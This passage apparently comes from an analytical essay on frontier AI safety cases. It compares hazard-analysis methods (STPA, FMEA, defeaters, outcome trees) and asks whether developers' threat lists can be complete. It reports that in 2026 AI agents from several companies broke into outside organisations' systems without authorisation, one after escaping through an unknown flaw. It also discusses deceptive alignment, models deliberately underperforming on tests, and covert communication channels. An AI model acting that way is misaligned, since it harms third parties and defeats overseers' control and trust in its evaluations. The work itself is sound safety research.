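The tools they recommend include fault trees, FMEA and STPA, so a developer who follows their advice would still miss any scenario that the analysts failed to think of. They also propose combining probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, as they found people do in all five industries they studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines). A guarantee based on how engineers built the system could cover routes that nobody has foreseen, as the claim about secure weights does. But developers train models rather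 than designing them part by part, so they can rarely offer such guarantees about a model's behaviour. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can prove.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older field of safety assurance, think that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice behind it. They mainly criticize developers for concentrating on deployment. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and calls it safe. Aerospace engineers also test, but their confidence in an aircraft comes mostly from decisions they made throughout its design.

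Earlier decisions can also help with threats that nobody has listed. A developer that removes information about pathogens from the training data may make many biological attacks harder, including some that its red team would never have tried. The developer still has to check whether the model can work out the missing information, but doesn't need to list each attack separately.

The most useful criticism by Feakins and colleagues is that the cyber template Barrett and colleagues used is missing an argument. In that template, the developer claims that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and supports this directly with evidence. Feakins and colleagues present the gap as a misuse of the notation, but it matters more than that because the claim has to cover every attack that nobody has invented yet. The missing argument is where the developer would give any reason to believe that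 the evidence covers such attacks.

Established practice does not supply that reason either. Feakins and colleagues give a sample argument that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim with arguments about two hazardous events, dangerous weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They acknowledge that there are many other such events, and that it is unclear which ones a frontier developer should identify. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues also describe best practice as dividing the overall claim into arguments about identified hazards. Older industries rely on lists too, but they have decades of accidents to help them decide what to include.

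Feakins and colleagues ask developers to account for "residual risk", the risk left after they have reduced a hazard as far as is practicable. This is easy to confuse with the remainder, which is the risk from unlisted threats. If filters stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon, the 1% that get through pose a residual risk from a known threat, and a named manager can decide whether to accept it. Nobody can make the same informed decision about an unlisted threat. A developer could document every residual risk thoroughly and still have no estimate of the remainder.

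There is some evidence that writing a safety case makes companies search more methodically. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of the British rules by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the rules improved hazard identification. Some companies were thinking about their operations in such a structured way for the first time. The review shows that companies searched better than before, which is less than Leveson or Touzet and colleagues would want.

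### When no search would be enough

Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published the essay as the three writers' own view. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines he can detect and tries to get better at detecting them, but he also needs some protection against those he still can't detect. Collman and colleagues find that AI companies do best at avoiding the dangers they can detect and largely ignore protection against those they can't.

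The objection is that a developer who lists likely pathways to harm can't guarantee that the list is exhaustive, and one who lists harmful outcomes instead can't guarantee that it has found every path to each one.

One of their reasons is that a capable AI system may search for gaps itself, so a small gap in the list need not mean a small risk. A bridge will probably stand if an inspector checks 99% of its bolts, but if a company defends 99% of its network, a skilled attacker will look for the other 1%. Collman and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the company might then succeed only 1% of the time.

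Collman and colleagues also doubt that developers can find a minimum set of abilities that a model would need before it could cause a given harm. A model might help to engineer a pathogen because it has practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn any skill quickly, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. A tripwire for one of these abilities would miss a model that relied on another. Dangerous abilities tend to improve together, which makes it more likely that some tripwire goes off. But Collman and colleagues conclude that a model that crosses a listed threshold may therefore have crossed unlisted ones as well, and protections against the listed danger may not work against the others.

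Collman and colleagues reviewed company frameworks from before April 2025, and companies have since replaced some of them. Their best example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which explicitly claimed completeness by promising a "compelling case" that no unevaluated threat model posed a substantial amount of risk. The same policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because Anthropic did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a risk does not show that the risk is small.

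The wording of the 2025 promise also did not rule out small threats that together exceed the limit. Collman and colleagues say a developer must show that the combined risk from all unevaluated threats is small. In the earlier example, the listed threats add up to 0.06%, and the limit is 0.1%. Five overlooked threats of 0.01% each would bring the total to as much as 0.11%, even though none of them is a substantial risk on its own.

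Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk, including the risk from threats that nobody has identified, even if the number is a guess. Leveson criticized the air traffic standard partly because its probabilities were guesses. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because a developer could label its number as a guess. Publishing a figure of 0.04% for the remaining risk would give critics something to dispute and reveal if a developer's figures added up to more than its own limit, but it would not be evidence that the remaining risk was that small.

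A list that nobody can prove complete may still be missing only small threats. Collman and colleagues also rely on the premise that the worst outcome of frontier AI has no bound short of extinction. Society could tolerate decades of car crashes before the three-point seat belt, because no crash could end civilisation and engineers could learn from each one. A developer with a fairly weak model that it can withdraw when something goes wrong is in much the same position as the early car makers, because it can discover a missed threat and correct the mistake. The objection is far stronger for a model that might be able to prevent the correction.

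Splitting outcomes by definition answers part of the objection, as the claim about secure weights shows. But someone must still establish that claim by looking for ways the weights could leave. The split narrows the developer's search, and Collman and colleagues can still raise their objection about the search that remains.

### Writing the doubts into the argument

Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes criticism of its own argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise developers to explore defeaters vigorously as they write the argument, and to record each one and how they resolved it. A reviewer can then see which objections the developer considered. This answers some of Leveson's complaint, since the developer can't present only favourable evidence without breaking the method's rules.

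Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of defeaters for arguments that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They say that confidence in a safety case involves both showing that the argument is logically sound and complete and expressing the degree of belief in the top claim as a probability. Such a checklist should cover completeness claims as well as doubts about particular tests. It could include the two gaps already noted in the cyber case, attacks by an AI system acting alone and non-financial harms. Each entry replaces a vague worry that something is missing with a specific point that the developer has to answer.

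Barrett and colleagues expect developers to have blind spots, so they recommend challengers inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. They also propose prioritizing defeaters by how much each could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much effort it would take to resolve. They estimated some of the probabilities by asking several language models to play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But the panel can only assign a probability to a doubt that is specific enough to describe.

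John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method called eliminative argumentation. It rests on an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon, that confidence in a claim should grow as people rule out reasons it might be false. More successful tests add little if they rule out nothing new. The developer identifies three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt. The table applies them to the claim that a model cannot help anyone to cause a blackout, which a developer supports with the evidence that the model failed the red team's tests of that ability.

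| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A customer has already used the model to shut down a substation |
| Undermining | The evidence | The model deliberately did badly in the tests |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The tests covered phishing and software flaws, but not the bribery of an engineer |

An overlooked threat is an undercutting defeater. The evidence may be accurate but cover too little, so the claim may still be false. The table therefore includes the completeness claim among the things a challenger should attack.

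### Whether a list of doubts is ever finished

A list of defeaters has much the same problem as a list of threats. To eliminate the doubt that a threat is missing, the developer has to name the threat or argue that none is left, and arguing that none is left is the completeness claim again. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, and they do not treat the result as a probability. A developer that has eliminated all nine defeaters it identified scores nine out of nine. If an outside reviewer then thinks of three more, the score becomes nine out of twelve, although the system has not changed. A perfect score may therefore result from a safe system or from a superficial search for defeaters.

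The comparison is still not exact. Threats can come from anywhere in the world, but defeaters apply to an argument, which has a finite number of claims, pieces of evidence and steps. A reviewer can look for all three kinds of defeater at every step, much as an STPA analyst asks the four questions about every command. This ensures that the reviewer challenges every step, but they may still not think of bribery when they reach the step about blackouts.

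Bloomfield and Rushby call their standard for when to stop indefeasibility. They borrow the idea from philosophers who hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if no further truth would undermine the reasons for it. In a safety case, the developer must be confident that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard does not require a complete list. If the listed threats total 0.06% against a limit of 0.1%, overlooking a threat of 0.01% would not breach the standard, because that threat would not change the decision on its own, but overlooking one of 0.05% would, because the total would exceed the limit.

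The standard sets out what a developer has to establish, but it provides no new way of establishing it. Probabilities don't provide one either, because Bloomfield and Rushby apply them only to arguments that are already sound. A calculation that assumes an argument is sound will not reveal that a serious threat is missing from it. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that some doubts will remain, and use probabilities to judge whether these are small enough to tolerate. That works for a doubt that somebody has stated, such as a 2% chance that a test was too easy.

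A developer can make the judgement harder to fake by asking other people to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. If a well-funded team spends months on it and finds only minor faults, that is better evidence than the developer's failure to find any. Someone still has to decide which of the team's doubts are "credible", and people who already believe the system is safe will dismiss more of them.

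## What each method has found and missed

Engineers can run two methods on the same system and compare what each one finds. Ideally, separate teams would work from the same design documents without knowing what had gone wrong with the system in service, and a referee would check their findings against the accidents. A few aviation studies come close to this. The studies of AI systems are smaller and did not use accidents as a check.

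### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image model that professional artists use. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such models. They then ran each method on three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters in a product, and an artist's use of that product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors gave feedback. The table shows the first two stages.

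| Stage | FMEA started from | Failure modes found | STPA started from | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 6 processing steps | 22 | 4 commands | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 3 functions | 14 | 6 commands | 16 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the lists differ. Both methods found the risk that a filter for non-English text would also delete new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find the product less useful. Only STPA found the risk that the team responsible for ethical requirements would send them to the product team too late. The FMEA missed it because its rows were steps in processing the data, which don't include messages between teams.

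An FMEA analyst could have added "agree on the requirements" as a seventh step, and the late message would probably have appeared in the analysis. The trial is therefore better evidence that STPA's diagram prompts an analyst to include people than that FMEA can't handle them. FMEA also produced priority scores, which STPA did not. The analyst rated each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three ratings, which gives a team some idea of where to start.

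One person led both analyses using the same interviews, so ideas from one could easily have entered the other. Two separate teams might have produced lists that differed more. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. But none of them had developed either method, so they had less at stake than most people who publish on STPA.

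### STPA alone on three AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a controller that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models for storyboards. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and the views of experts. The study used no second method, so it can't show what a list would have missed, but it is informative about which harms an analysis records at all.

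Only two of the 14 losses identified across the three systems concern death or injury, one involving the babies and the other the diabetic patients. The rest include the loss of patients' privacy, a doctor's credibility and an artist's creativity. A developer that defined unacceptable outcomes by a number of deaths would have excluded the other 12 before the analysis began, whichever method it then used.

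The study also found a gap in STPA itself. In all three cases, the analysis led to scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do and the safeguards do not keep up. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon write that traditional STPA does not typically consider such scenarios, because analysts have usually applied it to systems with fixed capabilities. A frontier developer's systems change in these ways routinely. The researchers added the category to PHASE, their adapted version of the method, but someone first had to notice that it was missing, just as someone has to notice a missing threat on a list. They describe their own types of scenario as "not exhaustive".

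They also had trouble deciding where a general-purpose system ends. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary because they could not tell whether a given hazard was controllable within it. They therefore analysed the making and sharing of one specific output, such as a storyboard. That made the analysis possible but left out everything else people might do with the model, which a safety case for a general-purpose model also has to cover.

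### Regulators try the method

Aviation has more experience with STPA. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 experts learned the method and applied it to real systems. The experts came from the FAA (the American aviation regulator, which sponsored the work), its European and Brazilian counterparts, the United Nations' aviation agency and NASA.

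One important strength of the design was that the systems had already been through the standard safety process, and the participants did not learn what had gone wrong in service until they had finished their own analyses. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that professional teams had missed. But they do not say how many, or measure how much the findings overlapped with those of the standard process.

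Their figures come from surveys instead. More than two-thirds of respondents agreed on every question, and all of them thought STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. The answers are useful evidence because most participants had worked in certification and safety assessment, but they are still the opinions of people who had just finished a series of meetings and workshops about the method.

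The evaluators were not neutral either. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (Van Houdt and Thomas, 2025) lists their affiliations as the FAA and MIT. I expect an unsuccessful trial would have been harder for them to publish, though nothing suggests that they hid one.

Thomas and Van Houdt also say that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and that without one "success is limited". A facilitator usually needs years of practice on large projects. This advice is sensible, but it makes the method hard to refute, because a defender can blame any poor result on an inexperienced team. It also raises the likely cost for AI companies. Mylius thinks that someone already working in system safety could learn enough for a pilot study within a few weeks.

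### Findings that came before the accidents

In an appendix, Thomas and Van Houdt summarise 60 published uses of STPA in aviation. Three of them are the most relevant to whether STPA finds what other methods miss.

In 2014, Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had already been reviewed, approved and flown for two years. The analysis identified a potentially catastrophic scenario and 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. Regulators later approved systems with the same intended functions in other aircraft, without using STPA. On two occasions, one of those systems unexpectedly shut down both of an aircraft's engines. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, both events happened just as the STPA analysis of the earlier system had predicted.

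This is the best piece of evidence for STPA, because the analysts made their prediction years before the shutdowns. But it is second-hand, and much of the story comes from Thomas himself.

The second trial is close to the ideal design. Thomas reported in 2020 on teams of professionals who independently applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to the same cooling system. No participant knew about the incidents that had occurred after the real system went into operation. Only the STPA analysis identified the flaws behind those incidents, which included unsafe behaviour by the automation and mistaken assumptions about its operators. An advocate of STPA published the result, which comes from a single cooling system.

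The third comes from MIT and the US Air Force. In 2017, separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft with automatic collision avoidance. One used STPA and the other functional hazard analysis (FHA), a standard method that starts from what each aircraft function does and how it could fail. The researchers sorted unsafe coordination between controllers into nine categories. The FHA missed five categories entirely, and these held about 45% of the known hazardous scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified.

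If both percentages refer to the same set of scenarios, the FHA found 45% of the remaining 55%, or about a quarter of the total. But the comparison favours STPA. The study came out of research on extending STPA to problems of coordination, so the team had specialised in what the nine categories cover. The 55% figure is also measured against the STPA findings, so STPA would score 100% no matter what it missed.

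Thomas and Van Houdt's summaries of these three trials don't mention anything that a standard method found and STPA missed. There may have been nothing, but a developer choosing between methods would need to know. If FMEA found ten hazards that STPA missed, for example, the developer would have a good reason to use both.

Engineers at the helicopter maker Bell used STPA alongside the standard processes and planned to add the new hazards to their existing analyses. They discovered that FHA could not represent some of the complex unsafe behaviours that STPA had revealed, because FHA allows only certain types of cause. They offered this as an explanation for why STPA finds different hazards. A developer's list of threats can have the same limitation. If every entry must name a dangerous ability and a threshold for it, the list cannot include a threat that arises from how teams work together.

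### Google's pilot

The Google pilot study that Mylius cites examined the reliability of the company's services. Two engineers did the work, which took five person-months if each gave it half their time. They found defects, and if Google had known about these from the start, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

This is a good result for the effort, but Google reported no comparison with a second team that spent the same five months on FMEA or on reading old incident reports. The four incidents had also already happened, which makes it easier to recognise a defect as the cause. Thomas again published the work with one co-author.

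### Whether a longer list covers more

Comparing methods by the number of hazards they find can be misleading, because the total depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides them. "The filter removes the wrong data" is one failure mode, but an analyst could also write it as six, one for each filter. In the study of the image generator, STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions from four commands at one stage and 16 from six commands at the next. These numbers are not evidence that the analyst covered the second stage less well.

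Speed has the same problem, because a team could find obvious hazards very quickly and never reach the important one. The defence company L3Harris found that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques, which helps a team with a deadline.

The overlap between two lists is more informative. Suppose that two teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If one team finds a hazards, the other finds b, and m of them are the same, then a rough estimate of the number that exist is

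N ≈ (a × b) / m.

If two teams each list 22 hazards and 11 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 44. Together the teams have found 33, so about 11 remain unlisted. If each team still lists 22 but 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 27, of which the teams have found 26. The safety case would then be missing about one hazard instead of about 11.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues do not give the number of findings that their two lists shared, so nobody can do this calculation for the image generator. Even with that number, it would be safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. One person led both analyses, which probably made the lists overlap more than independent ones would, and some hazards are harder for everyone to think of. Both effects lower the estimate.

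Counting hazards also gives a slow image the same weight as a catastrophe. The cooling-system trial avoided this by checking whether each method had found the flaws behind real incidents. That is a better test, but it covers only hazards that have already caused trouble. Developers hope never to have a record of incidents for the worst outcomes of frontier AI.

A Boeing chief pilot wanted proof that a team preparing an automated flight test had thought of "all the ways this thing can go wrong". The team ran an STPA and found many new scenarios, even though Boeing had already used the system for similar tests. The safety board accepted the results. The findings justified more confidence than before, but they did not give the pilot the proof he wanted, because finding many new scenarios in a familiar system also suggests that there may be more.

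### How developers score on looking for risks

These trials compare structured methods with one another, while frontier developers have mostly published lists of threats without describing a structured search. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the AI risk organisation SaferAI scored how much 12 companies promise to do in their published frameworks. They used 65 criteria, scoring each from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

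One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 results, so a company can point to exactly what it disputes. The median company scored 18% overall and 16% on identifying risks.

| What the researchers looked for | Range of scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification as a whole | 7% to 32% | OpenAI |
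| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | 0% to 10% | No company above 10% |
| Modelling how a risk could become a harm | 4% to 41% | Meta |

The row about unknown risks matters most for completeness. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding a category that was not already on its list. Most companies also did not explain why they had left certain categories out. Cohere did, saying that it excluded the risks of AI autonomy and self-replication because research on them was methodologically immature.

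Meta did best on modelling because of its threat scenarios, but no company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. A company that combined the best practice of every competitor would have scored 47% on risk identification, about three times the median.

The scores have several limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They read only the frameworks, so a company with a thorough private search and a short public document would score badly. They checked whether each commitment was present but could not judge whether it worked. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. The assessment is also not fully independent, because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and the criteria come from a standard that three of the six researchers, or their colleagues, helped write.

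A high score would not prove that a company's list was complete, because a company with an excellent policy can still miss a threat. The low scores are more informative, because they show that most companies had not publicly committed to the kind of search that a completeness claim would rest on.

### A test from 2026

In 2026, AI agents belonging to Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. A developer can check whether anyone's list of threats had included such events, but only lists written before July 2026 are a fair test. Anthropic's August Risk Report, which lists eight routes to catastrophe, came too late to count because the company was already citing recent cybersecurity incidents by then.

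The event to look for is a company's own agent entering a third party's system when nobody asked it to. The published lists contained several entries close to this.

| Company | Closest entry | What the entry does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help | Whether a model would do so when no attacker had set it that goal |
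| OpenAI | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and a separate category for loss of control | Whether an agent on an ordinary task would use the ability unasked |
| Google | Cyberattacks, and a model's ability to reason about how to reach its goals | Which harmful event the two might produce together |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by the company's own models | Whether entering a stranger's system to finish a task counts as sabotage |

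Read broadly, every company's list could be said to include the threat. OpenAI's category of loss of control, for example, seems broad enough to include almost anything an agent does without permission. But no entry in the table describes the event itself, so a strict reader could say that no company had listed it. The closest match comes from combining two entries, one for the ability to break in and another for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. A list that gives each threat its own experts and tests can leave a gap between two entries even when both are good.

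A more useful question is what someone reading the entry before July would have done about it. A tester could have used Meta's scenario to build a copy of a corporate network and measure whether the model could break in when told to. A high score would have been a warning, but the test would not have measured what agents do without being told, which is what the incidents concerned.

### What Mylius's hazards would have caught

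Mylius's analysis of a research agent, published in September 2025, also came close. One of the four hazards he printed is that the agent "creates unauthorized communication channels", for example by setting up covert connections to outside services. A security team that took this hazard seriously would probably have limited the agent's connections and investigated unexpected ones. Those measures might also have helped against break-ins, though Mylius was concerned with secret code getting out.

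He did not print the other 14 hazards, so the event may have been on his full list. But his scope made it easy to overlook, because he counted only losses to the AI company and treated the internet as outside the system.

Starting from a different loss could still have revealed the event. Mylius's losses include legal violations and damage to the company's reputation, and entering a stranger's network could cause both. An analyst who began with "the company breaks the law" and asked how the agent might cause that could well have thought of it. Mylius followed only the loss of intellectual property because his aim was to demonstrate the method. The choice of loss mattered more here than any of the four types of unsafe control action.

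An outcome tree would have included the event more reliably, but only if its top claim covered harm of that severity. In the split by intent and by the location of the weights, a break-in that nobody intended belongs with the unintended harms on the developer's own systems. But a break-in that cost its victim $5 million would fall far below OpenAI's 2025 threshold for severe harm, so a safety case using that threshold would not cover it, even though the tree has a branch for it.

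The developer could avoid this by treating an early event as unacceptable in itself, as Clymer and colleagues do with the theft of weights. The developer would then claim in the safety case that agents never act outside the systems they have permission to use. A single break-in, however little damage it did, would prove that claim false.

### Missing from the list or badly guarded

A break-in can happen because nobody listed the threat, which makes the completeness claim false. It can also happen because the developer listed the threat but guarded against it poorly, as happened with the Nimrod's fire hazard. In that case, one of the sub-claims is false.

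If a company missed the threat, it should search better, perhaps with STPA or a hostile team of reviewers. If it had already listed the threat, a longer list would only take staff away from the safeguards.

Before the incidents, Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' protections against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take. Most companies had therefore named the general problem but had little to offer against it. For the four companies whose agents broke in, weak protections explain the break-ins at least as well as a threat missing from the list. The public frameworks can't show which explanation is right, because a company might have had better protections than it published.

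Company records could show whether the company missed the threat or failed to apply its safeguard. A reviewer would need the dated list of threats, the safeguard attached to each entry, and evidence that the safeguard was on while the agent was running. If the list included agents exceeding their permissions but the safeguard was off, better hazard analysis would not have helped. If the staff had never discussed the possibility, the search for threats was at fault.

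### Judging a list after the event

Anyone who compares an old list with a known incident is likely to judge the list too generously or too harshly. In hindsight, a broad heading such as "loss of control" seems like a prediction of the break-ins, although it would fit many other events equally well. A critic can also fault the list for missing an entry that looks obvious now, forgetting how many other entries would have looked just as reasonable in 2025 and never came true.

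The same doubt applies to the reading of Mylius's hazard about communication channels, because its relevance is easy to see when one knows what to look for. Thomas and Van Houdt's survey has a similar weakness. Most participants thought STPA would catch the faults behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice does, but they answered after discussing those accidents in detail, and some had missed part of the discussion.

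The incidents are also a biased sample of threats. They include only events that happened and that somebody noticed, all of one type and at four companies. A list might have named the break-ins and missed something worse that has not happened yet, or it might have missed only the break-ins.

Most of these problems do not affect the engine shutdowns, because the analysis existed years before the events. A frontier developer could do the same by depositing a dated hazard analysis with an outside body before it puts a model to use. After a year, reviewers could count the incidents listed in the analysis, the incidents missing from it, and the predictions that had not come true. They would also need to agree beforehand how specific an entry must be to count as a match, so that a broad heading could not pass as a prediction of a particular incident.

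## Whether the remainder can be covered or only named

If a developer dates its hazard analysis, reviewers can, a year later, count the threats it missed. But a developer that has to decide now whether to release a model needs a reason to think the unlisted threats are small. People disagree about whether an exhaustive split of outcomes provides one.

Supporters of splitting point out that the tree already has a branch for attacks nobody has imagined. Sceptics reply that having a branch for these attacks is not evidence that they will fail. The claim that no unknown attack will succeed may even be harder to support than the original claim, because the developer has moved all the easy cases to the other branch.

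Supporters are right that the parent claim is true if both branches are true, and critics are right that the split gives no reason to believe the second branch. The dispute is therefore about whether a developer can have evidence about threats it cannot describe.

### The cyber template, level by level

The most detailed attempt to write such a branch is *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and six colleagues at GovAI and AISI. It sets out an inability argument about cyber risk, and it is the template that Barrett and colleagues analysed and Feakins and colleagues criticised. Goemans and colleagues call it a proof of concept and doubt that anyone could yet write a complete safety case for a frontier model.

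The safety case's top claim is that the system as a whole is safe to deploy. Goemans and colleagues state the threshold in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Without a numerical threshold, a developer can't calculate how much of the allowed risk is left for unlisted threats.

One level down, the developer divides the overall risk into domains. Goemans and colleagues give cyber, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples. A side claim states that the breakdown is adequate, meaning that the developer has found every major domain and that the acceptable risks in each do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support this claim with assessments by outside bodies, including governments, or with a hazard analysis such as STPA or FMEA, but they leave this whole level outside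 the scope of their template. The tree therefore begins with a list, and splits further down cannot add a domain that the list left out.

The developer then splits cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Novel attacks are new forms of AI-enabled attack that do not resemble known ones. Goemans and colleagues treat the two as opposites, so they call the completeness of this split "logically true" and give no evidence for it. That is reasonable for attacks, although the conventional branch includes only help to threat actors. The word "resemble" is also ambiguous. An ordinary phishing campaign that reaches a whole country in an hour resembles known attacks in its method but not in its effect, so the team responsible for each branch might assume the other had dealt with it. Goemans and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to treat attacks that AI makes larger or more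 frequent.

Under the conventional branch, the template goes back to listing threats, with each risk model combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A developer that considered five types of attacker, six methods and four types of target would have 120 combinations, but would miss any threat that used a seventh method. Goemans and colleagues do not try to make their own list exhaustive, and they warn that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer might need a national cybersecurity authority to tell it what is missing.

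The remainder is therefore split between two branches. An attack unlike any known one belongs in the novel branch, but a familiar type of attack that nobody listed belongs in the conventional branch, where the developer has only tests of the attacks it did list.

For each risk model, the developer then chooses proxy tasks. In the example, these are two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters in a test system. One set tests whether the AI model can find flaws and the other whether it can exploit them. The developer sets a threshold by estimating how people at different skill levels would score without the AI model, decides how to run the tests, and reports the results. Several of these steps need their own completeness claims.

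| What the developer divides | Parts | Type of division | Support for its completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Cyber, weapons, loss of control and others | List | Outside assessments or a hazard analysis |
| Cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks | Logical split | None, because the two are opposites |
| Conventional attacks | Combinations of attacker, method and target | List | Risk modelling by authoritative third parties, or outside review |
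| Adequacy of the proxy tasks | The choice of tasks and the scoring threshold | List | None, as an assumption |
| Ways to run the tests | Fully automated, automated with human oversight, or with human participants | List | Expert input |
| Reasons why a test might understate ability | Too little effort by the testers, or deliberate underperformance by the model | List | None, as an assumption |

The last row shows how easily a short list can leave something out. Testers might work hard and the model might do its best, but a month after release somebody might still discover a prompting method that doubles its score. Neither of the two reasons clearly covers that. Goemans and colleagues partly allow for it elsewhere by suggesting thresholds low enough to leave a margin. They conclude by calling uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

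### What supports the novel branch

The template attaches three pieces of evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks:

- The developer monitors how people use the system and how cyber threats in general are changing.
- A written protocol commits the developer to revising the safety case if monitoring uncovers a new risk.
- An emergency protocol explains how the developer would quickly take the system offline.

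This evidence is about the developer's monitoring and protocols, not about what the model can do. A model could invent a new attack every week even if its developer had excellent monitoring and two well-written protocols, so the evidence could all be sound and the claim still false. In the conventional branch, the developer argues that the model is unable to cause harm. Here, the developer argues that it would notice the harm and react.

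The evidence would better support a weaker claim, for example that the developer will stop any novel attack before it does unacceptable damage. This claim accepts that an attack may begin and may have some victims. Barrett and colleagues describe the choice in general terms. A developer can claim with little confidence that a system poses no cyber risk at all, or claim with more confidence that the probability of harm above a certain size is below a certain figure.

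Even the weaker claim needs the connecting argument that Feakins and colleagues found missing, and that argument has to work for attacks nobody can describe. A developer could base the argument on the model's limits, on safeguards that work against any threat, on the speed of its response, or on statistics from past reports.

### A step that every route needs

Suppose that every route to some harm includes a particular step, and that the model can neither perform this step nor help anyone else perform it. Then the model cannot cause the harm on its own, or enable anyone who cannot already perform the step to cause it. The developer needs evidence about only that step and does not have to list the routes.

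Someone who can already perform the step may still use the model for everything else. The argument therefore also assumes that such people are few, or that they could have caused the harm without the model.

The template's closest argument to this concerns the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues think that if a system can't help with those, another area of high concern is unlikely. This covers an unimagined attack only if that attack would be at least as hard as the easiest known one. The assumption is reasonable for human attackers, since somebody would probably have used an easier attack by now. But the template measures difficulty by human skill, from novices up to well-resourced states, and a model may find different things difficult. Writing a personal message to each of 50,000 employees in an afternoon is beyond any human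 novice but easy for a language model. A new attack that depended on volume could therefore rank as difficult by human standards and still be feasible for the model.

A developer can look in two ways for a step that every route must include. It can study the known routes and note what they share, but an unknown route may not share it, as in Collman and colleagues' example of the pathogen. It can also work from the harm itself. To alter the records on a hospital's server, somebody must gain the means to alter them. Every attack includes that step, but the step could be guessing a password, bribing a clerk or stealing the disk. A developer that tried to show that its model could not help with any of these would again face the problem of covering every route. The more certain it is that every route includes a step, the broader the step usually is, and the harder it is to show that the model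 can't help with it.

The argument works best for steps that depend on access. An agent with no network connection can't send commands to a distant machine, however clever it is, and a thief can't retrain a model without its weights. A claim that a model lacks a skill is less durable because the next model may have it. This problem already affects the template's example, the claim that a model can't help a non-expert find vulnerabilities. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own network. No developer could make the template's claim about such a model.

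### Safeguards that work whatever the threat

A developer can restrict a model's access without knowing what the model would do with it. OpenAI has relied heavily on such restrictions since July. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

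According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three parts and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. The parts differ in how much they depend on knowing the threat.

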